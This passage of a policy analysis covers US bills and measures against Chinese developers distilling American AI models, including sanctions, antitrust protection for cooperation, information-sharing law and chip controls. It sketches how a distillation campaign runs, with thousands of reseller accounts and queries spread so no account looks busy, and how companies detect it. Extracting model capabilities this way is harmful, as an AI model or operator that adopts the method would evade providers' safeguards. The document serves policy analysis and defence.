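The bill's main penalty is a place on the Entity List. An existing committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and other departments would vote by majority on whether to add attackers, suppliers of fraudulent accounts, and companies at least half owned by either. The required vote covers only attacks after Commerce completes its first assessment, so a developer that stopped before then would not face it. This limit may be meant to give developers a chance to reform, or it may be careless drafting. Because the committee's first deadline comes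 only 30 days after the assessment is due, there might be no one to vote on by then.

The president could go further and block a developer's property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Blocking freezes a company's assets in the United States and prohibits Americans from doing business with it. This power would also cover past attacks, but the bill would not require the president to use it.

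Most of these powers already exist. Commerce can add a company to the Entity List for acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, and the president can block property after declaring a national emergency. H.R. 8283 would mainly add deadlines, a public record and pressure to reach a decision. In its cost estimate, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the extra work to require five full-time employees and $35 million through 2031, and the penalties to affect very few people and companies.

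The guidance in H.R. 8283 would overlap with the standards in the AI Cyber Defense Act. NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, would be the obvious agency to write both. If Congress passed both bills, NIST could publish a single document. H.R. 8283 would set the deadline, as Johnson's account of the AI Cyber Defense Act doesn't give one.

In the Senate, Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, has put forward the BLADE Act, which also relies on punishment.

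### Antitrust law and cooperation between competitors

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, regardless of justification. A company found liable in a private antitrust case pays three times the damage it caused.

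If Anthropic told OpenAI which payment cards a group of fraudulent accounts had used, the exchange would probably survive the rule of reason, but a careful lawyer would want to study it first. If the two companies then agreed to refuse the same customers, a reseller could sue them for organising a boycott. The legal risk would be greater if they agreed to withhold a new model from the public for three months, because a court might consider that a restriction of output, which can be illegal per se.

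The companies might have a good reason for such a delay. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* explains that releasing a model only to trusted partners at first would postpone an attacker's chance to distil it. But the delay works only if every company with a comparable model joins in. If Anthropic held back a model while OpenAI sold an equally good one, the attacker would distil OpenAI's.

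Chris Meserole testified that members of the Frontier Model Forum had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. Talks within the forum would also leave out some developers, because its members do not include SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, or any start-up.

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, introduced in July, would reduce the legal risk. Whitesides leads the bill with Rep. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Sens. Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, and Harrigan cosponsors it. It covers six kinds of AI security risk, including theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security. Others include help with making weapons, threats to critical infrastructure and loss of human control over AI.

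The bill would give companies an *affirmative defence*. They could still be sued, but would escape liability if they proved that they had acted in good faith and solely to reduce one of the six risks. They would need internal controls to prevent what they learned from being used for other purposes, such as sales. Price-fixing and dividing up markets would remain illegal, according to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff. Before agreeing to delay or limit a release, companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing. The department could ask a court to stop cooperation that broke antitrust law, in some cases even if the companies had proved their defence.

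The word "exclusive" could cause trouble because blocking a distiller protects the owner's sales as well as national security, so a plaintiff could argue that security was not the only purpose. The companies might win, but only after an expensive case. Cautious lawyers may stay cautious, though less so than now. A Just Security article is more optimistic about the bill. It comes from the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors and supports the bill.

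The sponsors' model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. To reassure companies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a 2014 policy statement that antitrust should not be a "roadblock" to sharing information about cyber threats. But the statement could not bind private plaintiffs or state officials, and some companies remained hesitant. Congress passed the act 20 months later. Under it, sharing such information for cybersecurity purposes "shall not be considered a violation" of antitrust law. This is stronger protection than an affirmative defence, because a company doesn't have to prove that security was its exclusive purpose.

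It is unclear how far the 2015 law already covers distillation. Schiff's office says no equivalent protection exists for AI threats, but CNAS's *America’s AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) argues that the law may cover some of them but leaves companies uncertain. The law protects information about threats to the security of computer systems and the data on them, and excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service. Running a network of false accounts involves more than breaking terms of service, but the operator may never breach a system's security in the usual sense. CNAS recommends amending the law to mention unusual query patterns, API abuse and coordinated extraction.

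The law has also become unreliable. Congress let it lapse for more than six weeks beginning in September 2025, and again briefly the following winter. Since then, Congress has renewed it for only months at a time. One congressional staff member estimated that a lapse could cut the flow of cyber threat information by 80 to 90%. Sen. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, has blocked a long-term renewal and wants to remove the law's protection against lawsuits.

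### Which measures entered the defence bill

In June 2026, a coalition of more than 20 security experts and advocates asked congressional leaders to add H.R. 8283 and four bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence authorisation act, according to FDD Action's *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions* (2026). Huizenga filed an amendment to add the whole of H.R. 8283 to the House version (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026), but the filing does not show that the House adopted it. In mid-November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass H.R. 8283 in a student article, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026).

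Chip controls made clearer progress. In July, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) announced that the Senate version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) would include Banks' limits on exports of the most advanced AI chips. A news story that his office reposted as *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) said two more measures were likely to be added. One would require checks on where exported chips are, and the other would align allies' controls on chipmaking machines.

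The House version would extend the 2015 information-sharing law, which otherwise expires in December 2026, to 2035. In its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked negotiators in October to keep this provision. Renewal alone would not settle whether the law covers distillation.

The AI Cyber Defense Act came too late to be included in either the House or the Senate draft. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had both passed their versions by 15 October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Harrigan and Whitesides introduced their bill a week later, so negotiators or the full Senate would have to add it.

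### One campaign from detection to penalty

Suppose all of these measures are in force and a developer in Hangzhou wants to copy the programming skills of models from two American companies, Northstar and Meridian. The developer pays a reseller in Singapore for 10,000 accounts with each company and spreads its requests across them so that no account looks busy.

The AI Cyber Defense Act would first make a difference through the NIST standard. If the companies and their cloud platforms followed it, they would ask anyone buying accounts in bulk who the customers were. Some of the accounts would still get through. Two weeks later, Northstar would notice that 3,000 accounts shared a few payment cards and sent variations of one prompt. It would limit their usage and record the evidence in the format NIST recommends.

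Northstar now wants to warn Meridian. Under the Collaboration Act, it could send the card details and the prompt pattern the same day, whereas without the act its lawyers might spend weeks deciding what it may disclose. Meridian searches for the same details and pattern and finds 4,000 matching accounts on its own service. The two companies now know of a campaign of at least 7,000 accounts, but they have traced it only as far as the reseller.

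The intelligence agencies may know who is paying the reseller. Under NSTM-4, they would tell the companies, and the State Department would ask Singapore to investigate. H.R. 8283 would give Northstar and Meridian a confidential channel to the Commerce Department, which could combine their records with the intelligence and name the Hangzhou developer on its public list. The committee would vote on adding the developer and the reseller to the Entity List. The president could freeze the developer's American assets, or threaten to unless it stopped.

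All this could easily take a year, and by then the developer may have released its model. Since the penalties cannot recover the answers the developer collected, they can only discourage it and others from future distillation attacks.

The AI Cyber Defense Act would therefore help most before the developer has collected much data. It could also help later, because officials can build a stronger case from two companies' records if both use the same format. But it would not protect Northstar from an antitrust suit, reveal who hired the reseller or punish anyone. NIST's director could designate the reseller, but no reported provision would require American suppliers to stop doing business with it.

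### Whether defences are enough without penalties

Just Security argues that private defences cannot change the incentives of Chinese developers, which gain a great deal from distillation and risk little. Harrigan's description of the problem supports this. If rivals deliberately copy to save money, they remain free to keep trying under a voluntary standard for American companies.

A simple model shows what a penalty could add. Let V be the value of the copied skill to the attacker, C the cost of the campaign, L the loss from a penalty, and p the chance of receiving it. The attacker expects to gain

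V − C − pL

Suppose the data is worth $100 million to the attacker (V) and the campaign costs $15 million (C). With no penalty, the attacker gains $85 million. Defences that double the cost of the campaign still leave a gain of $70 million. A $500 million penalty would then make the campaign unprofitable only if the chance of punishment (p) is above 70/500, or 14%. But if the defences also halve the data's value, the gain before any penalty falls to $20 million, and any chance of punishment above 4% is enough. These figures are invented, but they show why defences and penalties work better together than either does alone.

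Defenders of the standards-first approach can also point out that a defence doesn't require knowing who the attacker is. In the Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026), Maldonado supports sanctions but argues that NIST standards would improve security "regardless of whether sanctions succeed".

There is some evidence that the Entity List does not stop distillation by itself. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu, now called Z.AI, in January 2025 over its alleged support for China's military modernisation. The US agencies say that Z.AI was distilling GPT-5.5 on a large scale by mid-2026. This is an imperfect test, because Z.AI had no reason to expect that stopping distillation would get it off the list, but it does show that a listed company can still reach American models through false accounts. The Entity List restricts exports of goods, software and technology,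 so it hurts a developer mainly by cutting off equipment that other Chinese companies can still buy.

### Attribution, retaliation and costs at home

Sanctions require the government to name a target, and a mistake could ruin an innocent company. Resellers make the right target hard to identify, since the name on an account may belong to someone three steps removed from the developer. The slips in the September advisory add to the concern about mistakes.

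Just Security replies that the bill would improve the evidence. The government already bases sanctions on records that the public seldom sees, and H.R. 8283 would require regular reports on each developer's methods and on how much distillation contributed to its models. These reports would improve a debate that has depended heavily on accusations from the affected companies. However, those companies would still supply much of the information and could choose what to share.

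China could also retaliate. Its Ministry of Commerce promised in July to defend the country's interests against sanctions, and a dispute in 2025 shows what that might mean. On 29 September the US Commerce Department extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, the same threshold that H.R. 8283 uses. Ten days later China announced broad new controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for cars, weapons and electronics. The two governments suspended these measures that November. Retaliation on that scale could cost American industry far more than a distillation campaign costs an AI company.

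Supporters of H.R. 8283 answer that the president would not have to impose sanctions. He could hold them back while he negotiated, and spare a developer that closed its accounts and made promises the United States could verify. According to Just Security, this discretion gives the bill its leverage. It is also a weakness, because a developer may reasonably expect the president to drop the threat in exchange for something he wants more, such as rare earths. In the model above, that expectation lowers p.

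Entity List designations would also hurt American companies. Uren (2026) reports in *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks* that 76 technology companies published a letter supporting open-weight models after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that such designations would be "on the table". Many American businesses use open-weight models, and the best ones come from the Chinese developers accused of distillation. Uren concludes that punishing those developers could help the frontier AI companies but would probably harm the wider economy.

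An Entity List designation would require American cloud companies to screen customers with ties to the developer. Blocking sanctions would go further, affecting payments and hosting, and would raise hard questions for firms with products built on a model such as Kimi. Just Security accepts these concerns and suggests that the government license some dealings and give companies time to end others. CBO expects the total cost to private companies to fall well below $214 million a year. That estimate is plausible if the government sanctions a few small resellers, but less so if it blocks Alibaba, whose wholesale site supplies many small American retailers.

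### Whether chip controls would do more

Uren regards hardware as the main contest. He cites two journalists who visited Chinese AI laboratories in May 2026, where nearly every researcher complained of lacking the computing power to train and run models. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

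Chip controls have a practical advantage over sanctions for distillation, because the government does not have to prove who sent which prompt. They also limit the parts of development that distillation cannot replace, such as training a strong base model. Javaheri and colleagues got their best results by combining distillation with reinforcement learning, which can take a lot of computing power.

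Advocates of action against distillation reply that distillation weakens the chip controls themselves. FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) calls it a loophole, since a developer can use American models' answers to make up for some of the computing power it lacks. The training itself can take very little computing power. Muennighoff and colleagues needed only about seven chip-hours, an amount no export control could realistically block. Developers also get around chip controls. Kratsios said that Moonshot had used some of Nvidia's most advanced hardware, and IAPS cites reports that DeepSeek trained its V4 model in China on restricted Nvidia chips.

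Chip controls probably do more to slow China's most capable models, while defences against distillation do more to protect a particular skill that an American company has just developed. The two do not compete for the same resources, because AI companies can strengthen identity checks and ban false accounts while the Commerce Department's export officials limit chip sales. According to CNAS, the department issued an interim rule on Chinese companies' remote access to chips on 16 November, so the administration is already tightening hardware controls while Congress considers the bills on distillation.

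The table compares the main measures.

| Measure | Trigger | Who acts | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Defense Act | None; NIST writes guidance in advance | NIST, then companies that choose to follow it | Better defences, but no reported penalty | Introduced 22 October 2026 |
| NSTM-4 | None in law | White House and federal agencies | Warnings, shared intelligence and diplomacy | White House policy since 23 April 2026 |
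| H.R. 8283 | Unauthorised extraction from an American closed model | Commerce Department, an export committee and the president | Public list, possible export limits and frozen assets | House committee approved it 43–0 on 22 April 2026 |
| Collaboration Act | Good-faith cooperation against a covered AI risk | AI companies, with Justice Department oversight | A defence against antitrust claims | Introduced 23 July 2026 |
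| 2015 information-sharing law | Sharing information about cyber threats | Companies and government | Antitrust protection, with unclear cover for distillation | Expires in December 2026 unless Congress renews it |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Export of advanced AI chips to foreign adversaries | Commerce Department and Congress | Restricted sales | Included in the Senate defence bill, July 2026 |
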